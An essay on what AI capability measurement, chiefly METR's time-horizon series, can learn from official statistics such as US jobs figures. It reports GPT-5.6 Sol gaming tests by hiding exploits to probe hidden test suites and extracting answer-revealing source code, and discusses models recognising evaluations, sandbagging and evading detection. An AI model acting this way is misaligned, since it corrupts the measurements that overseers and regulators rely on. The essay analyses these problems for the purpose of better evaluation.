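# What AI Capability Measurement Can Learn from Official Statistics

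## What official statistics are and how AI capability is tracked today

Official statistics are figures that a body with a legal mandate produces for public use under published professional rules. Examples include inflation, unemployment, population and gross domestic product. In most countries, these figures come from a statistical office, a government body whose main task is to collect and publish numbers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) in the United States and the Office for National Statistics in the United Kingdom are two such offices.

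Measures of AI capability are much newer than official statistics. Companies, non-profit groups and a few small government institutes produce them. Officials, investors and journalists already read them much as they read economic data, to judge how fast things are moving and whether to act. But nobody has written common rules for producing them, so readers have to work out how far to trust each producer separately.

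### The monthly US jobs figure

On 4 December 2026, BLS reported that US employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November. Economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Fox Business, whose audience is well to the right of public television's, led with the same figure in *US economy unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (Revell, 2026).

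The payroll number comes from a monthly survey in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) asks about 121,000 businesses and government agencies, which together run some 631,000 worksites, how many people were on the payroll in the pay period that includes the 12th. The unemployment rate comes from a separate survey of about 60,000 households, which the Census Bureau conducts for BLS, according to the BLS *Employment Situation Technical Note*. The payroll survey counts jobs and the household survey counts people, so somebody with two jobs appears twice in the first and once in the second. The two can seem to disagree. In November, payrolls shrank, but the unemployment rate also fell, from 4.1% to 4%. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* (2026) explains that the rate counts as unemployed only people without a job who are looking for one and available to take it, and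 that the labour force had shrunk by 178,000 people over the month.

The Federal Reserve is the user with the most at stake, since it sets interest rates partly based on the job market. In the week of the release, economists at the consultancy EY-Parthenon wrote that the Fed had little to worry about in the labour market and that they expected it to raise rates the following week (Hindustan Times, *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November*, 2026).

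People on opposite sides accept the figure even though it is inexact. By the Bureau of Labor Statistics's published threshold, a monthly payroll change has to reach about 116,000 to be statistically significant. The loss of 6,000 and the gain of 90,000 that economists had forecast both fall far short of that. In the same release, BLS cut its earlier figures for September and October by a combined 78,000 jobs, which it attributed to late returns from employers and recalculated seasonal factors. The Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* describes this as a deliberate trade between speed and accuracy, in which BLS publishes a preliminary estimate within about three weeks and corrects it as more information arrives.

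The opposed parties accept the procedure. BLS had published the sample, the definitions and the margin of error before anyone knew the November result, and had already set the date of the next report, 8 January 2027. A politician who dislikes a month's number can attack the method, but the same method produced the numbers he liked. This protection did not stop President Trump from dismissing the BLS commissioner in August 2025 after a weak jobs report, though the Fed and forecasters have kept using the figure.

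### The ten Fundamental Principles

The international principles behind such figures grew out of the end of central planning in Europe. Under planning, statistical offices reported on whether the plan had been fulfilled to the same authorities that had set it, and the public had little reason to believe the results. As the countries of central and eastern Europe changed their systems around 1990, their statisticians needed a written statement of a statistical office's duties to the public. The Conference of European Statisticians first adopted the principles in 1991, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*. The UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted them in 1992, and the UN Statistical Commission, which brings together chief statisticians from around the world, did so in 1994. The UN General Assembly endorsed them on 29 January 2014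 in resolution 68/261, *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*.

Principle 1 states that official statistics serve the government, the economy and the public. It requires agencies to compile useful statistics and release them impartially, because citizens are entitled to public information.

Under Principle 2, the agency must use only professional criteria to decide how to collect, process, store and present data, in order to keep the public's trust. Under Principle 5, it may choose any type of source, whether surveys or administrative records, but must weigh quality, timeliness, cost and the burden on respondents.

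Principle 3 requires agencies to publish their sources, methods and procedures so that readers can interpret the data correctly, and Principle 7 requires the laws governing the statistical system to be public. Principle 4 entitles agencies to comment when someone, such as a minister, misreads or misuses their figures, but does not require them to.

Principle 6 requires agencies to keep data about any individual person or company strictly confidential and to use it only for statistics. Without that assurance, many employers would not fill in a payroll return honestly, or at all, for fear that a competitor or a tax inspector would read it.

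The remaining three principles make figures consistent across agencies and countries. Agencies within a country coordinate (Principle 8) and use international concepts, classifications and methods (Principle 9), and countries cooperate to improve one another's systems (Principle 10). This work makes it possible to compare one country's unemployment rate with another's.

The principles do not bind states. The Assembly endorsed them as a recommendation and attached no penalty for ignoring them. In the preamble, it stressed that "legal and institutional frameworks" have to guarantee them, which leaves enforcement to each country's own law. The Statistical Commission has since backed a Consultative Advisory Board on the principles, but the board can only advise.

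### AI in statistics, statistics on AI, and AI capability

Statistical offices also use AI. Tam (2026), in *Verify and Protect Before You Trust*, asks whether a labour-force estimate is still sound when AI helped to make it. He had an AI assistant write and run the code for a new sampling method. The method met its precision targets with a sample 80% smaller on a synthetic population and 90% smaller on real Australian census records. Tam insists that before an office adopts such work, an auditor must check it without relying on the assistant's own output. He compares this procedure with the ten principles and finds that it directly engages three of them.

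Statistical offices also measure AI adoption. Brookings' *Counting AI* cites a Census Bureau survey in which about 18% of US firms, as of December 2025, reported using AI in the previous two weeks. The value of that use is harder to measure. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, estimate that only about 3% of ChatGPT's weekly users were paying subscribers in May 2025, so national accounts, which record market transactions, miss most of what users gain. These figures describe firms and households, and models could become far more capable in a year when the share of firms using them stayed the same.

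Measuring AI capability means finding out what a system can do when given a task. The usual instrument is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. When a developer repeats a measure over successive models, the results form a capability series, which shows change over time. These series have no common rules. Capability measurement overlaps a little with economic statistics. Brookings suggests that statisticians could use benchmark scores to adjust software price indices for quality, in which case capability scores would help determine measured growth.

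### Who makes today's capability series

| Series | Maker | What it reports | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | METR, a non-profit research group | Length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time | Researchers and officials concerned with autonomous AI |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI, a research organisation | One score per model, combined from many benchmarks | Researchers and forecasters |
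| Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis, a company | Weighted average of several benchmarks | Businesses choosing a model |
| Verified ARC-AGI scores | ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit | Share of abstract puzzles solved | AI researchers and contest entrants |
| Cyber series | UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body | How demanding a hacking task models can complete | Ministers and officials |
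| System cards | Each frontier developer | Test results and safety findings for one new model | Customers, officials, press |

Each organization that tracks AI capability sets its own methods and rules. Epoch AI uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the test-takers together, so it can place two models on the same scale even if they never took the same benchmarks. Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself and changes which ones it includes with each numbered version of its index. ARC Prize keeps its verification puzzles private to stop developers from training on them, and labels scores "verified" only after checking them. UK AISI is part of a government department and tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers.

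System cards are documents that developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish alongside a new model. The developer picks the tests, the card's wording and the test harness, which is the software around the model (tools, memory, prompts, retries). The harness can change the model's score.

METR's publication terms are the best documented of the group. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives METR's policy, which is to publish once a model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. METR doesn't promise to cover every model or to publish by a set date. In May 2026 its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without an estimate.

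METR works inside AI companies on the companies' terms, whereas an employer in the BLS survey has no say in what BLS publishes. Developers grant METR access at their discretion, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which describes how four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. On 5 November 2026 they reported that AI progress there was running at very roughly twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR thought most useful, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, while the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7. METR attributed the gap to unreleased models in its data, an explanation outsiders cannot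 check.

### How a time horizon is calculated

METR's measure appears more often than any other in arguments about the speed of AI progress, and its arithmetic is easy to follow. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) set out the method, and METR has kept its core.

The measurement begins with a suite of tasks. The version METR introduced in January 2026 has 228. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides them into 157 software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks, five research-engineering projects, and 66 software actions that take a person less than a minute. Tasks in the original suite ranged from one second to 30 hours. One three-second task was to identify which of four files is a shell script, and one eight-hour task was to speed up a trading simulator, with a goal of thirtyfold.

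METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates. It relies on these estimates most for the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had human timings.

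Next an AI agent, meaning a model plus its test harness, attempts each task about six times (eight in the original study). Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring without doing the work. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$p(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

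Here *t* is the length of the task in human time, and *h* and *β* are fitted for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the formula gives one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

If a model has *h* = 120 minutes and *β* = 0.86, the curve gives it a 50% chance of success on a two-hour task, about 77% on a half-hour task and about 23% on an eight-hour one. Setting the formula equal to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives its 80% horizon, which is *h* divided by 4 to the power 1/*β*, or about 24 minutes. This fivefold gap is typical. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

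METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons against the models' release dates, which implies a constant doubling time. It estimated that time at 207 days for 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. Over that period the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. Individual horizons are much less certain than the slope. In January 2026 METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly resampling the task families (groups of broadly similar tasks), the tasks and the runs. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) counts about 80 families, so the suite is less varied than one with 228 unrelated tasks.

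The name is easy to misread. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works; agents usually finish such tasks several times faster. Nor does it mean that the AI has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Even Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, which republishes the series, first defines the horizon as the longest task a model can complete, and gives the correct method lower down. The human times are also based on people new to the job, such as freelance contractors. Somebody who knew the codebase would often be quicker.

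The formula also assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at Berkeley, replaced this straight line with a flexible curve in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. The curve is nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes, so longer tasks in that range are barely harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

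By May 2026 the suite was too easy to measure the strongest models well, and METR marked every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next capability update, came out on 20 November. It added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One of the open-ended tasks was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. People have to score work like that, whereas the tasks in the earlier suite were checked automatically.

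## The argument for treating AI capability like an official statistic

Statistical offices follow rules like the ten principles because people who distrust one another have to use the same numbers. The argument for holding AI capability figures to similar rules has four premises:

1. Parties with opposed interests must act on the same capability figures.
2. Most organisations able to produce those figures have a stake in what they show.
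3. In such a case accuracy alone does not earn trust, whereas public commitments about the producer's conduct do.
4. AI capability measurement is like official statistics in these respects.

If all of this is true, the makers of capability series need to make the same commitments as statistical offices. A dispute over one of Anthropic's numbers in autumn 2026 shows how much of this argument holds in practice.

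### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out the precautions the company will take as its models improve. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that one threshold is the point at which AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development. In August 2026 it said its models had not reached the threshold. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' November report of a doubled pace alongside Anthropic's policy and wrote that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

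People with different interests care about this number. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public while METR was investigating. An investor might take a doubling of the pace to mean better products sooner, while a regulator might take it to mean less time to check them.

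But Huang and Trump could oppose a slowdown without accepting METR's estimate, whereas the Federal Reserve can hardly set interest rates without looking at the jobs figures. The claim that people "must act on the same figures" is therefore still partly a prediction. It is closest to true in documents that many governments endorse, such as the International AI Safety Report, which is backed by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. In October 2025, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) introduced an early update to that report. It gave policymakers two measures of progress, neither produced by a statistical office. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, had risen from about 10% to 25% since the start of the year, and the length of task AI could complete with a 50% success rate had grown from about 40 minutes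 to over two hours between January and August.

The companies' stake is easier to establish. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that AI companies have been the main source of details about the technology and its risks, and that the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves. Anthropic wrote the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether its models have reached it. Some of METR's evidence also came from Anthropic's own measurements and staff. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the 95% interval for the speed-up ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Employees who used the best internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The company's interests could push such numbers either way, because fast progress helps to sell shares but a reading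 just under two postpones expensive precautions. An outsider therefore can't simply adjust the figure to allow for bias.

METR's range for the speed-up, 1.3 to 3, includes values on both sides of the threshold, but a more accurate estimate would not have settled the dispute either, because the answer also depends on what is counted. Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. AI alone then makes research about 1.8 times as fast if METR meant 80% of the extra progress, or about 1.7 times as fast if it meant a share of the multiplier (2 to the power 0.8). So an honest analyst could put Anthropic at the threshold by counting all the acceleration, or below it by counting only what AI caused.

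With that much room for judgement, readers have to look at how the producer behaved. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the August report that Anthropic published with the private version that METR read. In public, Anthropic said AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and said the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Brinsa is a commentator, and his account is second-hand. If he is right, Anthropic's public statement was a defensible reading of the evidence, but it left out the possibility that the true figure exceeded two, which was the doubt that mattered most to anybody watching the threshold. A statistical office bound by Principle 2 would struggle to defend the same omission.

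METR made its own commitment before publishing *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reserving the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on what was missing. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check but defended them as the right tradeoff. Because of METR's commitment, readers could tell how much of the conclusion they were taking on trust, even though they couldn't see the redacted evidence.

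### Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 proposal

Five years earlier, Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge University and Jack Clark of Anthropic had argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) that governments should build the capacity to do this work themselves. Governments already used measures like inflation to run the economy, they wrote, but learned about AI by occasionally convening experts, which was too slow and haphazard. The paper distinguished measurement, which is gathering information that reduces uncertainty, from monitoring, which is repeating a measurement so that changes show up. A capability series is monitoring in this sense.

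They wanted governments to monitor both AI already in use and AI still in development. For AI in use, they wanted continuous testing for properties such as bias and robustness, following the example of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2019, NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that many performed unequally across demographic groups. For AI in development, governments could track benchmark scores, the volume of research in each field and the computing power used for new models, and look closely at areas that mattered for policy, such as hacking. Where no good measure existed, as in robotics, governments could pay for one or run a competition.

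Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments set the objectives and own the core datasets and tools, though they could subcontract specialist work to universities and companies. They suggested starting with small pilot projects, each for a named policy user, because they feared that a measurement body would produce numbers that no one used to make decisions.

Governments were slow to take this up. Two years later, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reported in *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) that the UK government still lacked the infrastructure to track AI developments. It again recommended pilots, such as a public register of harms. The report also cited the European Commission's AI Watch project, which had found that private benchmarks and competitions drove much recent progress, but that policymakers could not tell from the scores alone what AI systems could do.

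Since then governments have built something narrower than the 2021 proposal, but with deeper access to developers. UK AISI and its American counterpart CAISSI (called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, until autumn 2026) employ public servants who test advanced models. Whittlestone and Clark had expected governments to examine only what any customer could buy, and said they did not want officials to seek privileged access to companies' internal information. That restriction would now exclude much of what matters. For example, METR's evidence of acceleration at Anthropic depended on three internal models that were stronger than any on sale. UK AISI's agreements with developers already allow it to go beyond that restriction. Broad monitoring of AI in use has lagged behind. NIST reported in March 2026 that methods and even shared terms for monitoring systems after release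 were still at an early stage.

Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments did nothing, the knowledge gap between companies and governments would widen, lawmakers would be caught by surprise, and the private sector would fund measurement schemes that suited its commercial interests. The gap did widen, but they were too pessimistic about how measurement would be funded, since non-profits such as METR and Epoch AI did much of it.

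### When the thing being measured adapts

The proposal assumed that AI can be measured much as prices can. A serious objection is that AI models, unlike prices, can be trained by their developers on the tests that will be used to judge them, and some can tell when they are being tested.

Official figures have a version of this problem. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social programmes in the same decade. He argued that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor.

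For years, ministers and police chiefs in England and Wales judged police forces by the number of crimes their own officers recorded. In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority withdrew its mark of quality, the National Statistics designation, from the police figures. That November the police inspectorate estimated, in *Crime-recording: Making the Victim Count*, that forces were failing to record 19% of the crimes the public reported to them, more than 800,000 a year. The inspectors blamed poor supervision, poor knowledge of the rules and pressure over performance. A committee of MPs had already criticised the use of targets.

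Britain also had a measure of crime that police targets could not affect, a survey asking households whether they had been victims. By 2013 the Office for National Statistics had noticed that crime was falling faster in the police figures than in the survey, which suggested that the police were recording a smaller share of offences. It could detect this because it had a second source, collected by people who gained nothing from a lower count.

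Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco think AI makes the problem much worse. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2026), they define a measurement trap as what happens when a measure stops being a good one because people have made it a target. School tests and sales bonuses produce the same trap, but only if a person understands the measure, works out how to exploit it and makes the effort to do it. They give the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. They argue that an AI model can optimise for test conditions without any engineer telling it to.

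They overstate how quickly models adapt when they say it happens during evaluation. Testing does not normally change a model's weights, the numbers set during training. The adaptation usually happens between one model and the next, when developers train on similar tasks or when test questions leak into the training data. For instance, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally mixed several standard benchmarks into GPT-4's training set. However, an agent can find and exploit a flaw in a test within a single run.

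That happened when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in a hidden test suite. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with its standard test harness. The time horizon then depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs:

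| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement, so it had to rely partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, the company it was assessing. It still concluded that the model fell short of the critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, based partly on those scores and partly on the long-term trend.

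Reviewers can look for cheating within a run, but training on similar tasks is harder to detect, and critics of METR's series say it makes the series easy to game. The original suite had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models improved during 2025. The task descriptions were public, so a developer could buy or generate training data on the same subjects, mainly machine learning and hacking contests. Passing one or two extra tasks would noticeably raise a model's horizon. A developer could do this without meaning to game the series, because customers also want models that are good at those subjects.

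In a post for METR (2026), one of the main contributors to the time horizon study largely accepts the underlying point, writing that any task a computer can grade can also become a training exercise. Avoiding exaggerated scores altogether would mean building more realistic exercises than the AI companies do, which is hard. The contributor argues that the long-run slope matters more than any one model's horizon, and that even large errors in the human timings change the slope little. This is a good answer to the problem of noisy timings but a weaker one to the problem of training, because if each generation of models trains harder on this kind of task than the last, the error grows over time and steepens the slope.

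Developers find the human-graded tasks that METR added in November harder to train on, because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a computer can check the result. Models did worse than people on one of the new tasks, scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. The results depend partly on the graders' judgement, but these tasks could provide a check on other measures of AI capability, as the household survey did for police crime figures.

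The comparison with official statistics is weaker when it comes to incentives. An employer gains nothing by changing the answers on a payroll return, because the return is confidential and is added into a national total. A model's score is published under its own name, its developer has reasons to want it high, and the model can be optimised for the test. The developer is therefore more like a police force with a target. But a police officer who leaves a burglary off the books has not reduced burglary, whereas a developer who trains a model on hacking tasks has probably made it better at hacking. Part of the higher score is therefore probably real, but we cannot tell how much from the score alone.

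There is also no close parallel among survey respondents to a model recognising that it is being tested. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about the evaluation environment, and warned that a future model which misbehaved less might only have learned to avoid detection. A model that recognised a capability test could also underperform on purpose, which would make its score too low.

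AI capability measurement resembles official statistics in who uses the figures and who has a stake in them, but the thing being measured behaves differently, so the same commitments would not be enough. Makers of capability series would need to announce in advance how they will treat cheating, which BLS has never had to do for employers. They would also have to limit what they publish about their methods, because developers could train on any tasks that METR published, whereas BLS can publish its questionnaire. Gasser and colleagues go further, calling for benchmarks that expire unless revalidated, outside reviews of whether a metric still tracks what it should, and evaluators with different incentives. They also warn against combining everything into one score, which is relevant to whether a single official series would be better than several competing ones.

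### Trusted without official status

Perhaps nobody needs to make new commitments if people already trust the figures from METR and Epoch AI, which are cited constantly even though neither organization has a legal mandate. Fox writes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that METR's chart is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. Even Witkin, a hostile critic, concedes the chart's influence in *Against the METR graph* and quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". Rodriguez says the November report on Anthropic changed the minds of some experts who had thought self-improving AI was further off, although most of the evidence behind it was missing.

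But METR has behaved quite like a careful statistical office. In March 2026, METR (2026) announced that it had made a modelling mistake, and that correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The January post said that Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon might as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5, and complained that readers overstate the precision of the series. Principle 4 entitles statistical agencies to make this kind of complaint. These habits give people a reason to trust METR that doesn't depend on legal status, so its reputation is some evidence that conduct earns trust.

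Citations are also weak evidence of trust. The jobs figures matter because people use them even when they dislike the result, which is often not true of METR's series. Witkin argues that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that its human timings come from a small, biased sample of its staff's peers. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points to internal OpenAI and Google data suggesting that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks imply. At an 80% success rate, he says, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Official status would not answer these reasonable objections, although Naam's alternative also relies on figures that the companies chose to release.

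Official procedure would also have a drawback because it is slow, and Bengio and colleagues found that even an annual report could not keep up with AI. But under an informal system, METR needs other people's permission to keep its promises. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation before METR could publish it. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, and that it understood OpenAI to be checking only for confidential material. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

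## Defining what an AI capability number counts

A statistical office decides what it is counting before it designs a survey. The everyday word "unemployed" can describe a laid-off welder, a student who would take a job if offered one, or a waiter who works six hours a week and wants forty. A government could report a high or low unemployment rate depending on which of them it counted.

### How statisticians agreed on unemployment

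The International Conference of Labour Statisticians sets the international standard for who counts as unemployed. The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour, convenes it about every five years, with delegates from governments, employers' organisations and trade unions. Under the definition it adopted in 1982 and refined in 2013, people are unemployed only if they had no job in the survey's reference period, had recently looked for one (usually in the past four weeks) and could start within about two weeks. Anyone who did at least one hour of paid work in the week counts as employed. So a welder without a job is unemployed if he has been applying for jobs and could start soon, a student without a job is not unemployed until she starts looking, and a waiter who worked one short shift that week is employed.

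Changing the definition requires a new resolution of the conference. Resolutions do not bind countries, and national offices depart from them on some points. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, counts workers on temporary layoff as unemployed even if they are not looking for another job. But it discloses this difference, and a government that wanted a more flattering definition would have to abandon the standard publicly.

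BLS also publishes six measures every month, because no single definition suits everyone:

| Measure | Who it counts |
|---|---|
| U-1 | People unemployed for 15 weeks or longer |
| U-2 | People who lost a job or finished a temporary one |
| U-3 | Everyone who meets the standard definition: the official rate |
| U-4 | U-3 plus "discouraged" workers, who have stopped looking because they think there is no job for them |
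| U-5 | U-4 plus others who want a job, are available and have looked in the past year, but not in the past four weeks |
| U-6 | U-5 plus part-time workers who want full-time work |

In April 2020, when the pandemic had closed much of the US economy, BLS initially reported U-3, the official unemployment rate, at 14.7% and U-6 at 22.8%. Critics who think the official rate hides hardship can quote U-6, which includes our waiter. But they can't easily pass U-6 off as the official rate, because BLS has named the headline measure in advance and publishes the other five beside it, whether or not they are flattering.

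### What capability figures leave open

Nobody convenes such a conference for AI, so each maker of a capability series chooses its own definition.

One choice is whether the number measures a model or a whole system. Before a full evaluation, METR tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, picks a suitable test harness (sometimes a commercial one, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex) and fixes failures that seem to come from the setup. METR's time horizon therefore measures a model in a harness that METR chose for it. ARC Prize's standard test puts every model in the same bare harness.

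The makers of a capability number also have to decide how much reasoning and spending to allow. Developers sell the same model at several reasoning levels, which control how much it thinks before it acts. On ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the level. ARC Prize's testing policy caps any single run at $10,000, but the six standard runs that ARC Prize listed for Astra cost between $26,098 and $49,791 each, so a reader who assumed the cap applied would have misunderstood the score.

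The tested version of a model may not be the one on sale. METR's time horizon page covers only public models, while its November study of Anthropic relied on internal ones. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, gives two other examples. In 2025 critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal build. After launching Astra in September 2026, OpenAI raised the score it gave for its older GPT-5.6 Sol on the ExploitBench test from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy. Customers need to know what the product does, whereas a regulator worried about theft or misuse inside the company needs to know what the strongest version does. Both numbers are useful, but they need different names.

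METR reports time horizons at both 50% and 80% success rates, and the 50% figure gets most of the attention. In a note on the limits of the series, a main contributor to METR's study warns that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean that people can hand tasks of that length to an AI. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. METR reads both horizons off the same two-parameter curve, so the 80% horizon is not a fully independent measurement, and it can fall when a model improves on very long tasks. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with almost no errors in them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99%, and the estimated horizon of every model would be zero.

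The note also corrects several other readings of the series:

- **Fields of work.** Horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen they are 40 to 100 times shorter.
- **Automation.** Doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI can do alone. An AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, which take people longer to sort out.
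- **Human times.** Averaging the human times in the ordinary way, instead of with the geometric mean, would make tasks about 25% longer. METR also leaves out people who failed a task, and including them would lengthen it further.
- **Very long horizons.** Every task in the suite is self-contained, but most human projects that last months involve other people. So it's unclear whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works entirely alone.

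These are mostly decisions that any maker of the series would have to make, not errors in METR's work. For unemployment statistics, the conference has already made the equivalent decisions. The choice of tasks is another such decision. When METR left out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, most models' 50% horizons barely changed, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: does a cheated task count?

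METR's horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended.

The three ways of treating cheating measure different things. Counting it as failure measures how long a task the model completes by the rules. This figure is cautious, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting it as success measures how often the model can get a passing grade by any means. This is useful to know, but a model that finds the answer to a long task in hidden source code has not done the work, so the 270-hour figure does not measure the length of work the model can do. Dropping the runs is the least informative option, because it left METR with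 no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. As a result, the interval around 71 hours runs up to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

The choice also changes the ranking. *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, places Sol at 11.3 hours roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both.

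METR already had a standard rule, and it listed the resulting 11.3 hours first but did not treat the figure as robust. BLS faced a similar problem in April 2020, when survey interviewers recorded many people sent home because of the pandemic as employed but absent from work instead of unemployed on temporary layoff. BLS estimated that the correct classification would have raised the unemployment rate by almost five percentage points. It left the answers as recorded, published 14.7%, and explained the problem in the same release. Readers got a number produced the same way as the previous month's, along with the estimated size of the error.

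Treating METR's figures this way would have made 11.3 hours the headline, with the other two as named alternatives. That would not have made the figure accurate, since its interval extends well past 16 hours, the point beyond which METR's suite is unreliable. The rule for choosing the headline would therefore also need to specify when to publish none, for instance when reviewers find cheating in more than a set share of runs. METR also notes that its prompts and the wording of its instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the share of runs with cheating would be worth publishing for every model.

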